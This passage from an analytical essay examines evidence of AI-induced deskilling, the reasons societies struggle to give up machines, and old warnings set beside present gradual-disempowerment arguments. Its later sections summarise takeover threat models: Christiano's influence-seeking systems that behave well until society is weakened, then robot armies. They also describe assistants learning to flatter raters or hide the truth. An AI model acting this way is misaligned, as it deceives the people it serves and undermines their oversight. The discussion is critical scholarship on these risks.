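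Few people may choose to do this without encouragement. When Shen and Tamkin first tried their experiment, on a different recruiting site, 35% of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after more explicit warnings.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Some had an AI agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and their games worked better, but they did much worse on questions about the code they had just submitted.

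Everyone then had to add features to the game with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, the agent's users did worse. On this small job, better starting code roughly made up for poorer understanding, but it might not over years of changes to the same program. Beginners with the agent also produced code as accurate as the experts' while understanding less of it, so an employer who saw only the finished game couldn't have told the two groups apart.

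These students said they understood less with the agent but preferred it anyway because it was quick and easy. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's AI group likewise reported learning less than the other programmers reported. These people mostly didn't make the mistake Thamus expected, which was to take borrowed knowledge for their own. The students seem to have traded understanding for speed and ease, which may have been sensible for a game they would never see again.

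Designers can make the trade less harmful, as GPT Tutor's did. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning when its rules barred it from giving answers. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a teaching system whose users made immediate gains about half a standard deviation larger than those of people using a plain assistant. However, the system wasn't clearly better than a language model set up as a teacher, and outperforming a plain assistant shows little if plain assistants hinder learning.

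All of these experiments were short, and they mostly tested whether people gain a skill, not whether they lose one they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies mostly observe students and novices and can't follow them for years afterwards, while records of everyday AI use come mostly from skilled workers and don't show what anyone is learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for a longer-term effect in field data and finds that newer groups of learners practise in a way consistent with AI use, but its tests can't establish that AI caused the change.

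A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members do. If experienced programmers can still find errors but trainees never learn to, the skill disappears when the experienced ones retire. The experiments give reason to worry about this, although nobody has yet observed AI causing it.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best evidence on losing an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

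Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, on days when the AI was off, the figure was 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who were used to the AI became less motivated and focused without it.

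The number of examinations also rose between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but there is no record of how long they spent looking. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, per examination in both periods.

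*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since looked for the same effect and not found it. It followed 13 doctors through more than 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% with it, and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but this was no real improvement on their original rate once the researchers allowed for differences between the patients.

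Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had lost a habit of attention that they could recover, but still knew what an adenoma looks like. However, the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a real loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%.

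### Which lost skills matter

Even a proven loss of skill might not matter, because people can lose a skill without losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of satellite navigation replacing navigation by the stars.

Some of the losses in the experiments matter more than others. An adult who gets slower at fractions has lost little, since a calculator is always nearby and rarely wrong. The programmers' weakness at finding errors is more serious, because they need that skill to catch bad code written by an AI. Similarly, a doctor who has stopped looking carefully can't notice what the AI has missed. People can safely lose a skill when they have some other way of checking the machine that replaced it. A sailor can safely rely on satellites, for example, as long as he can check his position against a lighthouse and a chart.

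The sailor is still more vulnerable than before if the satellite signal fails. How much this matters depends on how often the signal fails and how badly he navigates without it.

### When reliance pays

Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor makes the right diagnosis in 80% of cases without AI. After years of relying on AI she gets 90% right with it, but only 60% without it. If the AI is missing in a fraction *m* of her cases, her overall success rate is:

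90% × (1 − *m*) + 60% × *m* = 90% − 30% × *m*

If she had never used the AI, she would get 80% right. Relying on it therefore makes her more accurate overall unless *m*, the share of the time it is missing, exceeds one third, and few hospitals would tolerate a system that unreliable. If a better AI let her get 99% right, relying on it would help until it was missing almost half the time. The models in the experiments above were weaker than those available at the end of 2026, so the benefits of using AI have probably grown since.

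The doctor could also keep her skill by practising, so the danger of careless reliance is not a reason to give up AI. Suppose that switching the AI off for one case in ten is enough to keep her at 80% without it. She then gets 89% right on days when the AI is available, instead of 90%, but does much better when it is unavailable than she would without practice. With these figures, practising raises her overall accuracy if the AI is unavailable more than about 5% of the time. She might avoid even that small loss of accuracy by making her own diagnosis before looking at the AI's.

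The calculation also assumes that the doctor does better with AI than she used to do without it. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI on, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. If the AI caused that drop, doctors who relied on it did worse even when it was working. The difference could be chance, and Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. But they also note that doctors working without AI in such trials may have done worse than usual because they were used to having it. Part of the apparent benefit of AI would then come from the harm it had done to the comparison group.

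People can also do worse with AI because they put too little effort into using it. Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish mathematics trial, later ran an experiment with 193 teachers at a chain of private schools. He told FutureEd that teachers may have been using AI to replace their own work on lesson plans and homework, interacting with it very little, and that the results weren't good enough.

### What the calculation leaves out

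An average doesn't show whether failures happen together. Imagine a country with a hundred clinics that each lose their AI on one day in ten. With the figures above, their doctors get 87% of diagnoses right on average. If the failures happen on different days, about ten clinics are without AI at any time, and they can send their difficult cases to the other ninety. If all the clinics use the same provider, they lose the AI on the same day and have nowhere to send those cases. The average is still 87%, but on those days doctors across the country get only 60% of diagnoses right. Thamus's Egyptians didn't face this danger, because losing one scroll left the others readable.

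The share of time without AI also varies, depending on how quickly people can repair the system. If engineers can fix it in a day, a breakdown once a month keeps that share well below one third. If the people who understood the system have retired and nobody has replaced them, one breakdown could last for years, or never end, as in Forster's story.

Losing skill can also make the machine's help less valuable while it works. Suppose the doctor's 90% comes from an AI that is right 80% of the time and a doctor who catches half of its mistakes:

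80% + ½ × 20% = 90%

If she gradually stops catching mistakes, her success rate with AI falls to 80%, the same as she once managed alone. Her reliance then removes the advantage that justified it, and she loses a lot when the AI doesn't work. An AI that made almost no mistakes wouldn't have this problem, but somebody would need to be able to verify that it was so reliable.

The calculation doesn't help when there is no right answer to count. Suppose a woman asks an AI whether to leave her husband. Nobody can mark the reply right or wrong without knowing what she wants from life, and she may be asking partly because she doesn't know. Weizenbaum doubted that computers could understand such concerns. But people have long taken problems like this to friends and priests, and they often discover what they want by talking to someone. So she isn't necessarily giving up the decision by asking an AI.

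Some people did seem to give it up in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, which came from one week in December 2025. Some asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, sent them, and came back for the next message, sometimes more than a hundred times. A few asked whether to shower or eat first. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases were rare everywhere. The most common kind, in which the AI could seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of all conversations, though that would be 76,000 a day for a service with a hundred million daily conversations.

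Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when people showed signs of regretting what they had done on the AI's advice, but above average when they had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't realized it was false. A company that trained its AI to maximize ratings would therefore learn about the harm that people noticed, but not about the rest. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may also mean that some people simply like being told what to do.

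These records can't show whether anyone became less able to make decisions. The researchers used AI models to sort individual conversations and couldn't follow a user from one to the next. Someone who asked for a hundred messages may have been very bad at writing to partners before AI existed, or may have been learning from the examples. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or more and give some of them an assistant that asked what they wanted before advising them. They could then ask both groups how they felt about their decisions and see how well they made the next one alone.

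## Can a society stop depending on its machines?

Someone who thinks she relies too much on an AI assistant can give it up for a month. A society can't do this so easily, because its members depend on each other's machines as well as their own. A man who has never touched a computer still gets his pension through one, and his doctor, bank and grocer all need theirs. Butler claimed in 1863 that if people couldn't destroy their machines, they were already slaves. Several later writers asked, more usefully, what stops people from giving machines up.

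### Competition, comfort and habit

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that the most efficient method displaces all the others. He called such methods "technique", including those used in advertising, office management and the training of athletes as well as machinery. He thought that once people have measured which method gets the best result, they no longer really choose. A surgeon performs the operation he knows will save more patients, and an army that keeps its old rifles loses to one that has replaced them. Butler had described mill owners and their machinery in much the same way, but Ellul extended the idea to nearly everything people do.

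According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, Ellul thought that technique as a whole had outgrown human control even if people could govern individual technologies. A country could therefore ban a dangerous pesticide without refuting him. The officials who enforced the ban would need laboratories, inspections and statistics, which are all technique too. This makes his theory very hard to test. When Ellul put it to a conference, Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that his notion of technique was too broad. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of the theory but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster".

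Efficiency also depends on what people want. A canteen feeds four people faster than a family dinner does, but a family that wants an evening together doesn't count the dinner as a failure. The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, reports Ellul's answer that people still talk about happiness and justice but no longer know what these would require, so they argue only about means. That is sometimes true, but Germany still closes most shops on Sundays, even though this leaves expensive buildings idle one day in seven.

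Ellul thought people couldn't withdraw because they would lose to someone else. The American critic Lewis Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, thought they didn't want to because they got so much in return. He believed that two kinds of technology had existed side by side for thousands of years. In the "democratic" kind, farmers and craftsmen direct their own tools on a small scale. The "authoritarian" kind began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organized thousands of people into work gangs, armies and bureaucracies. These could build pyramids, but their weakness was that the people in them might disobey.

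Mumford thought automation was removing that weakness. He also saw that modern systems, unlike the pharaohs, share their products with everyone, which he called a "magnificent bribe". People can have food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that only a few had enjoyed before. In exchange, they must ask for nothing the system doesn't provide and take what it offers in the amounts it requires. He wrote, "Once one opts for the system no further choice remains."

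Mumford's idea of a bribe explains people's cooperation much better than force does. But medical care is an odd thing to call a bribe. A mother who accepts antibiotics for her child has made a good decision, and she would make it again if she knew everything Mumford knew. The bargain is worse for her grandchildren. She can compare life before and after the system, but they are born into it and may never learn another way to live. Mumford also makes the alternative look too attractive. He says that no slave-driver's whip left its mark on the pottery of fifth-century Athens, but slaves probably worked in some of the potteries.

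His own examples show that "no further choice" is an exaggeration. He noticed that childbirth was moving away from hospital routine and back towards the mother's initiative, and he thought people could redesign car-crowded cities for walking. He said he was giving a warning, not a prediction. He wanted to keep the real benefits of modern technology but cut the system back until it allowed people to do things in other ways.

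Winner's own explanation is that people's aims change to fit the tools they have, which he called "reverse adaptation". In a large technical system, hardly anyone first wants something, then chooses a tool, uses it and judges the result, although people usually imagine using tools this way. Consumers meet the product only at the end. Employees work in the middle, where they have to be fast and accurate, and they begin to apply the same standards to the rest of their lives. Winner gives the example of speed-reading courses, which treat reading as a way to take in the most information per minute, though a slow reader may have more time to think.

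Suppose a school buys a program that can mark only multiple-choice tests. Teachers set more of those tests because they don't have to mark them, and after some years the school judges its teachers by the scores. If a parent then proposes going back to essays, the head will object that essays are slow to mark and hard to compare. Both objections are correct, but the school has forgotten that it once wanted to teach children to write. It now judges tests by standards that it took from the program and that the program is therefore bound to meet.

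Winner's theory sounds like technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it, but he preferred to call the problem "somnambulism", or sleepwalking. In his account, people build a new order piece by piece without discussing it, though they could in principle wake up and discuss it. If Ellul is right, ending the dependence on machines would take an agreement among competitors, so that nobody loses by holding back. If Mumford is right, people would need to accept fewer goods or find another way to produce them. If Winner is right, neither would be enough, because people would first have to remember what else they might want.

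### Unplugging something to see what it does

The nuclear chemist Glenn Seaborg wrote that technology is a human construction, so people can tear it down and change it at will. Winner called this "almost pure fantasy". People add new technologies and scrap obsolete ones, he said, but nobody takes apart a large system that still works. Still, he thought Seaborg had accidentally suggested a good way to learn.

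In Winner's version, a group agrees in advance to do without something for a while, such as cars, television or the telephone. They record every discomfort, as a doctor might record an addict's withdrawal symptoms. Then they decide whether to take it back, and on what terms. An office or a school could also disconnect an important part of its equipment and study the confusion that followed. Winner called this "epistemological Luddism", an idea that Nordmann traces to the political and artistic modernism of the twentieth century. Winner ruled out sledgehammers and anything that would endanger someone's life.

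If ten families give up the telephone, they will miss invitations that everyone else arranges by phone, so the trial makes life without telephones look lonelier than it would be if the whole town gave them up. But they still benefit from other people's telephones. If one of them has a heart attack in the street, a passer-by can call an ambulance, so the trial also makes life without telephones look safer than it would be.

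Winner's boldest suggestion was to stop repairing systems as they break down. He complained that society spent huge sums propping up failing motorways, suburbs, water supplies, power systems and sewers, and thought it might be better to let them die and look for something new. This is hard to reconcile with his promise not to endanger anyone. A farmer with a well might manage without the water company, but a family on the tenth floor of a city block couldn't. Forster's underground cities break down in this way, and the people living there have no time to find an alternative.

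Winner also suggested rules for new technology. Ordinary people should be able to understand it, it should be easy to change, and people should judge it more harshly the more dependence it creates. These rules are most useful before a system becomes essential. He admitted that they sounded utopian, because existing technology had already taken up the available space and resources.

### Drifting into dependence

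Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, took up the question in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). In an early copy of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he had read a passage about how people might lose control of intelligent machines, and it troubled him. He learned only when he turned the page that Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, had written it.

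Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One bomb gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. He discussed the passage anyway because he saw some merit in its reasoning and thought that condemning its author did not answer it. Nothing in the reasoning justifies violence, and most of it is older than Kaczynski. Butler had already compared people's future to that of domestic animals, and Wiener had worried about machines people couldn't follow.

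Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. He argues that people would then let machines make more and more decisions because the results would be better, without deliberately handing over power or having it seized from them. Meanwhile, society would become so complicated that people could no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently. They would then have to accept whatever the machines decided, because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

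The last step doesn't follow, here or in Butler's letter, because people who can't give up a whole system may still be able to overrule decisions made within it. To support it, Kaczynski would have to rely on his other claim, that people can no longer judge the decisions. Even if that were true, they might compare results or ask a second machine to criticize the first. But a second machine helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes, and it might well make them if both learned from the same data.

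He also argued that if people kept control of the machines, a small elite would run the large systems and wouldn't need anyone else. The elite might exterminate the rest if it was cruel, but a kind one would keep them healthy, give them hobbies and treat anyone who was dissatisfied. This could happen even if machines didn't make their own decisions, and Wiener had feared something like it when he wrote about governments using machines to control people.

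Joy showed the passage to friends, including the computer designer Danny Hillis. When they discussed Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy wasn't reassured, and the warnings about dependence suggest why. Forster's characters don't act because they get used to each change.

Joy himself was most afraid of robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that could copy themselves, and he proposed that people give up some kinds of research. It is much easier not to build something than to withdraw it once people depend on it. A reply to Joy in *The Invisible Future* calls him "clearly no Luddite" and compares him to Albert Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer, who warned about nuclear technology from inside physics. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because governments kept building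 nuclear weapons despite Oppenheimer's warnings, although they also agreed to limit them.

### A ban that lasted ten thousand years

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set more than ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a religious war against computers and conscious robots. Herbert describes the war only briefly, but its main rule survives as a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." An old woman tells the hero, Paul Atreides, that people once handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that other people with machines then enslaved them. In her account, the danger came from the machines' owners, as in Kaczynski's second case.

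Herbert's society has learned to do without computers. Specially trained people called Mentats calculate and analyse for the nobles who employ them. Navigators guide starships with the help of a drug called spice, which gives them glimpses of the future. So people have regained abilities that Forster's characters lost for good. But spice comes from only one planet, and Paul defeats the emperor partly by threatening to destroy the supply. People now depend on a drug instead of computers, and most of them still live under hereditary rulers.

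Herbert's rule bans machines according to what they do, rather than by age as the Erewhonians did. This fits the danger better but is harder to apply. For example, a pocket calculator does something that only minds used to do, and a chess program does more, but neither is much like a human mind. Herbert's glossary mentions two planets, Ix and Richese, that escaped the worst of the war and still make the best machines.

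A law against thinking machines would need inspectors everywhere, and anyone who broke it secretly might gain a large advantage. In *Dune*, religion removes much of the need for inspectors, because it has taught people to find such machines disgusting. This is like Winner's reverse adaptation, except that people have adapted their wishes to the absence of a technology. Herbert could stipulate that the taboo lasted, but real countries would have to keep an agreement to ban the machines until their people stopped wanting them.

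### Resistance, and what it achieves

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech researcher Petr Jedlička objects that recent accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out people's resistance. He concentrates on Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He considers both largely deterministic because people in them hardly organize or fight back.

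Jedlička especially criticizes both accounts for including only positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. If AI replaces workers, for example, they lose influence over the government, which may then do less to protect the jobs that remain. The accounts leave out negative feedback, in which a change causes a reaction against itself. Workers who lose their jobs might strike or elect politicians who tax automation, and companies would then replace fewer people. A forecast without negative feedback will nearly always end in disaster, much as a forecast of a room's temperature that included the heater but not the thermostat would show the room getting hotter and hotter.

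People have often resisted machines. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and English farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on AI, some activists have gone on hunger strike against AI companies, and others have tried to sabotage AI by corrupting the data it learns from. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier victims of automation.

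But people have resisted machines much more often than they have given them up. The Luddites lost, and the textile industry went on mechanizing. The farm workers did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose work Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots. Machines still took over threshing eventually. The Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios didn't have to give it up. These are real gains, since controlling a machine includes setting the terms of its use, but they are poor evidence that people could do without it.

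Kulveit and colleagues also answer part of the objection, since they expect security forces with AI to hold off a potential revolution. Jedlička rightly replies that they treat conflict only in passing, but their point is important. Uprisings have often succeeded because soldiers refused to shoot. If AI replaced soldiers as well as workers, the old forms of resistance could fail just when people most needed them, so the historical examples apply better the earlier people resist.

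Jedlička thinks people may well resist early, because they can react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, if enough people believe that AI is about to surpass them, they may force governments to stop it, which would keep their prediction from coming true. He calls a reaction powerful enough to redirect AI a "social singularity". This also makes old warnings harder to judge, because Butler's prediction could turn out to be false partly because people had read it.

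Failed resistance may also make things worse. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or attachments depend on AI, and radicals who want to get rid of it. Crushing a revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by those who came through it. Societies have so far usually escaped their technological traps, but nobody would be alive to study a trap that had killed everyone. He accepts that people could still lose control of AI permanently.

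Jedlička's discussion of lock-in partly supports the pessimists. Lock-in means that an early choice becomes hard to reverse because so much else comes to depend on it. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 set the distance between the rails for most new railways. As Jedlička argues, the act shows that politics can direct technology, but it also shows that the best time to choose is early. A later change is possible if everyone makes it together. In 1886, railways across the American South changed their gauge by moving the rails on thousands of miles of track in about two days, but the region kept its railways.

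### Switching off a product, a company or a function

Whether a society can stop using AI depends on what it would have to switch off. It could withdraw one product, such as a particular AI model, close one company and all its models, or give up a whole function, such as having AI write software, whoever makes the AI. People often take success in withdrawing one product as evidence that they could manage the other two.

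Governments can withdraw a product. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were restored on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The department already had this legal power, and the company complied. This counts against the idea that nobody can stop an advanced machine once it is in use.

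But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and customers could use other models in the meantime, including those of Anthropic's competitors. It therefore tested whether people could do without two particular models, not AI as a whole. The return of the models doesn't prove that people depended on them, since a government may lift a restriction for many other reasons. Officials made the decision, so the public could influence it only to the extent that it could influence them.

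OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

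These protests fit Jedlička's argument that people respond to technology collectively, but the protesters were trying to keep a machine. Jedlička expects people to form bonds with AI systems that seem responsive and always available, and he cites an experiment in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak. Mumford's bribe consisted mostly of goods and services, which another supplier can usually provide, but someone attached to a particular AI model may not accept even a more capable substitute.

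GPT-4o's users also had very little power. They could complain or cancel their subscriptions, but they couldn't run the model without OpenAI. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy. This makes users less dependent on the company, but it also means that neither the company nor a government can easily withdraw the model. A society therefore can't fully protect people from losing a model and also keep the ability to recall a dangerous one.

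Closing a whole company would be harder, because its rivals would have to take on its work. If people still wanted the same amount of AI, the rivals would have to grow by:

extra capacity needed = company's share ÷ (1 − company's share)

To replace a company with 20% of the market, the others would have to increase their capacity by 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. To replace one with half the market, they would have to double it. They couldn't do that in a weekend if they lacked the chips and electricity. Customers would also have to adapt and retest their software. A government could make the switch easier by requiring essential services to have a second supplier ready, though that would cost money every year and might never be needed.

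Having rivals doesn't help if society needs to give up the function itself. Most successful reversals have kept the function. After governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases destroying the ozone layer, refrigerators used other gases. Germany shut its last nuclear power stations in 2023 and got its electricity from other sources. Passengers did lose supersonic flight when Concorde stopped flying in 2003, but few had ever been able to afford it. People have found it much easier to give up a technology when they had a substitute or when hardly anyone needed what it did.

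Software development shows how quickly a machine can become hard to give up. By Anthropic's own figures, if its engineers stopped using AI and went back to their 2024 rate, each would produce only about 2% as much code as now. The company managed at that rate in 2024, and some of the extra code may not be worth much, so the loss might be less serious than it sounds. But the engineers would also have to maintain all the code that Claude had written since then. People who give up a machine can't simply go back to how things were before, because they have since built other things that need it.

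The pessimists are therefore most convincing about whole functions, especially those where no substitute exists and people have stopped practising. Even there, a society could keep trained people for the tasks it can't do without and use AI for the rest. It would first have to know which tasks those are, and Winner's method is a simple way to find out. The 19 days without Anthropic's best models could have served as a trial if organizations had recorded what they did instead. A pensions office could run its own trial by switching off its AI for a week in a quiet month, with the system on standby in case payments were at risk. Its staff would learn which jobs they could still do, which took too long, and which nobody missed.

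## How closely the old warnings match present concerns about AI

According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments pay pensions partly because they need their citizens. Their 2025 argument for gradual disempowerment is about what could happen once that need disappears. It resembles several of the old warnings, but the resemblance is easy to overrate, because a reader who already knows the argument will tend to find it in older books.

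### What happens when nobody needs people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states today mostly give people what they want. People influence these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the influence people have without trying, because these systems depend on them. Someone can buy coffee in an unfamiliar city because farmers, shippers and baristas wanted wages, and he can pay for it because somebody wanted his work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. A belief that killed everyone who held it would die out too.

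AI could remove institutions' need for people. Earlier machines took over single tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work, but AI may eventually do nearly all the thinking that people do now. Companies, armies and ministries that still relied on people would then lose to those that relied on AI. People would also stop training for work they expected to lose. If students think AI will soon translate everything, few will spend five years learning Japanese, and the shortage of translators will become another reason to use AI.

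Kulveit and colleagues don't count on the state to rescue people from a failing economy, because the damage spreads to the state as well. A state might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages. But people would then depend on the state's generosity, and the state would rely less on their taxes and have less need for them to prosper. This would give it more power over them. Companies can also spend their profits on influencing politicians and the public, as tobacco companies did for decades.

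Some of the most useful evidence for present concerns about AI comes from countries whose governments live on oil revenue. These governments depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. Norway seems to be an exception, because it has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before anyone found the oil. Perhaps people can win rights only when rulers need them, but can keep those rights once rulers no longer do. That would be good news for existing democracies. Norway is an incomplete test, though, since its government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army.

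### How it might end

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, had already described people losing control of society without any clear moment when it happened. In the first half of his account, which he calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning becomes extremely good at achieving whatever people can measure. A program can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because nobody can score that quickly. So police forces become better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and companies become better at making profits than at serving customers. People notice and correct the measures for a while, until the corrections become too complicated for them.

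The second half is about systems that seek influence. Training tests a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because that is how it would gain influence. It would then make itself useful until a war or a cyberattack left society too weak to recover from a widespread failure of its machines. After that, the system would have nothing more to gain by behaving well.

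Readers could easily miss how violent this might be. In the comments under the post, Carl Shulman complained that a Vox article had read Christiano as describing a future without robot armies. Christiano agreed that such armies were an important part of the second half, but thought it would be too late to prevent disaster by the time they appeared. He guessed that a robot takeover might come within about a year of things going wrong. Čapek's *R.U.R.* has the same two stages, dependence and then revolt.

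In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to a permanent catastrophe. In the "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes it abruptly. In the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms weaken society until some event makes it collapse. Her example of the accumulative route is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed trust, and household devices are full of security holes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people and governments are too suspicious to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

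Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is so connected that a local failure can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic only partly supports this argument, because it reached almost everywhere but most governments and supply chains survived it.

"The Machine Stops" fits the accumulative route better than it fits gradual disempowerment. Forster's people get used to one small fault after another until the whole system fails. Kasirzadeh wants regulators in different sectors to share what they see, so that somebody notices when small problems are adding up. Vashti can't notice this because the committee refuses to tell her who else has complained. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, doesn't require anything to break down. Asimov's Machines, which run the world economy smoothly and explain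 nothing, are a closer match for it.

Kasirzadeh names Butler, Turing and Wiener as forerunners of the conventional worry about superintelligence, which she labels "decisive". But Turing's remark is too short to classify, and Butler fits poorly because his machines take ages to surpass people, and people help them throughout.

### The mechanisms compared

In the table, "same" means an older work describes the same cause with the same effect. "Partly" means it describes only one of the two, or a much simpler version. The present arguments come from Kulveit and colleagues unless another name follows.

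| Present argument | Closest earlier version | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Competition ruins those who won't hand work to machines | Butler's *Erewhon*: people with inferior machines fall behind | Same |
| Machines work too fast for people to oversee | Wiener in 1960: criticism comes after the damage | Same |
| Machines pursue what people can measure, not what they want (Christiano) | Wiener's bottle factory | Same |
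| Prosperity hides the loss of influence | Asimov's Machines | Same |
| Civilization continues with nobody conscious in it | Eliot's parliament of machines | Same |
| Systems gain influence by being useful (Christiano) | Butler's *Erewhon*: machines "serve that they may rule" | Partly |
| Workers lose leverage along with their jobs | Vonnegut's Homestead | Partly |
| Machines produce most of the culture | Forster's button for literature | Partly |
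| Small harms add up until one event causes collapse (Kasirzadeh) | Forster's Mending Apparatus | Partly |
| Training rewards machines for winning people's approval (Christiano) | Turing's schoolmaster | Partly |
| Institutions serve people because they need them | None; Butler applies the reasoning to machines | Absent |
| Lost influence over one institution weakens influence over others | None | Absent |

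Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the idea of a civilization that keeps growing after consciousness has gone, which he called a "Disneyland with no children". Eliot had the same idea 135 years before Bostrom.

Butler thought the machines' kindness would depend on their need for people, which is surprisingly close to what Kulveit and colleagues argue about governments and companies. They compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, where Butler compared them to horses and dogs. But Butler never asked why Parliament or mill owners took any notice of ordinary people. He may not have thought they did, since most English working men couldn't vote in 1863.

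Vonnegut shows people who have lost their jobs and their political influence, but he never suggests that the government once listened to machinists because it needed them.

### What each side leaves out

The older writers didn't foresee that machines would learn from their users' approval. Turing came closest with a schoolmaster who rewards and punishes a machine, but a schoolmaster is supposed to know the right answer. Companies now train AI assistants partly on ratings from people who may not know it, and an assistant can get a good rating by flattering them. Asimov's Machines hide the truth because a law requires them to prevent harm, but an assistant could learn to do the same from its ratings alone.

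Most of the older stories also put everybody under a single system. Forster and Campbell each have one Machine, Williamson's humanoids share one brain, and Asimov has only four computers for the whole world. Today many companies sell competing AI products. This makes Forster's ending less likely, and a customer who dislikes one assistant can try another. But competition also makes stopping harder, because a company that slows down may lose its customers. Forster's Central Committee could have slowed the Machine down without losing business to anyone. Butler and Čapek wrote about competition, but mostly among the people who buy machines.

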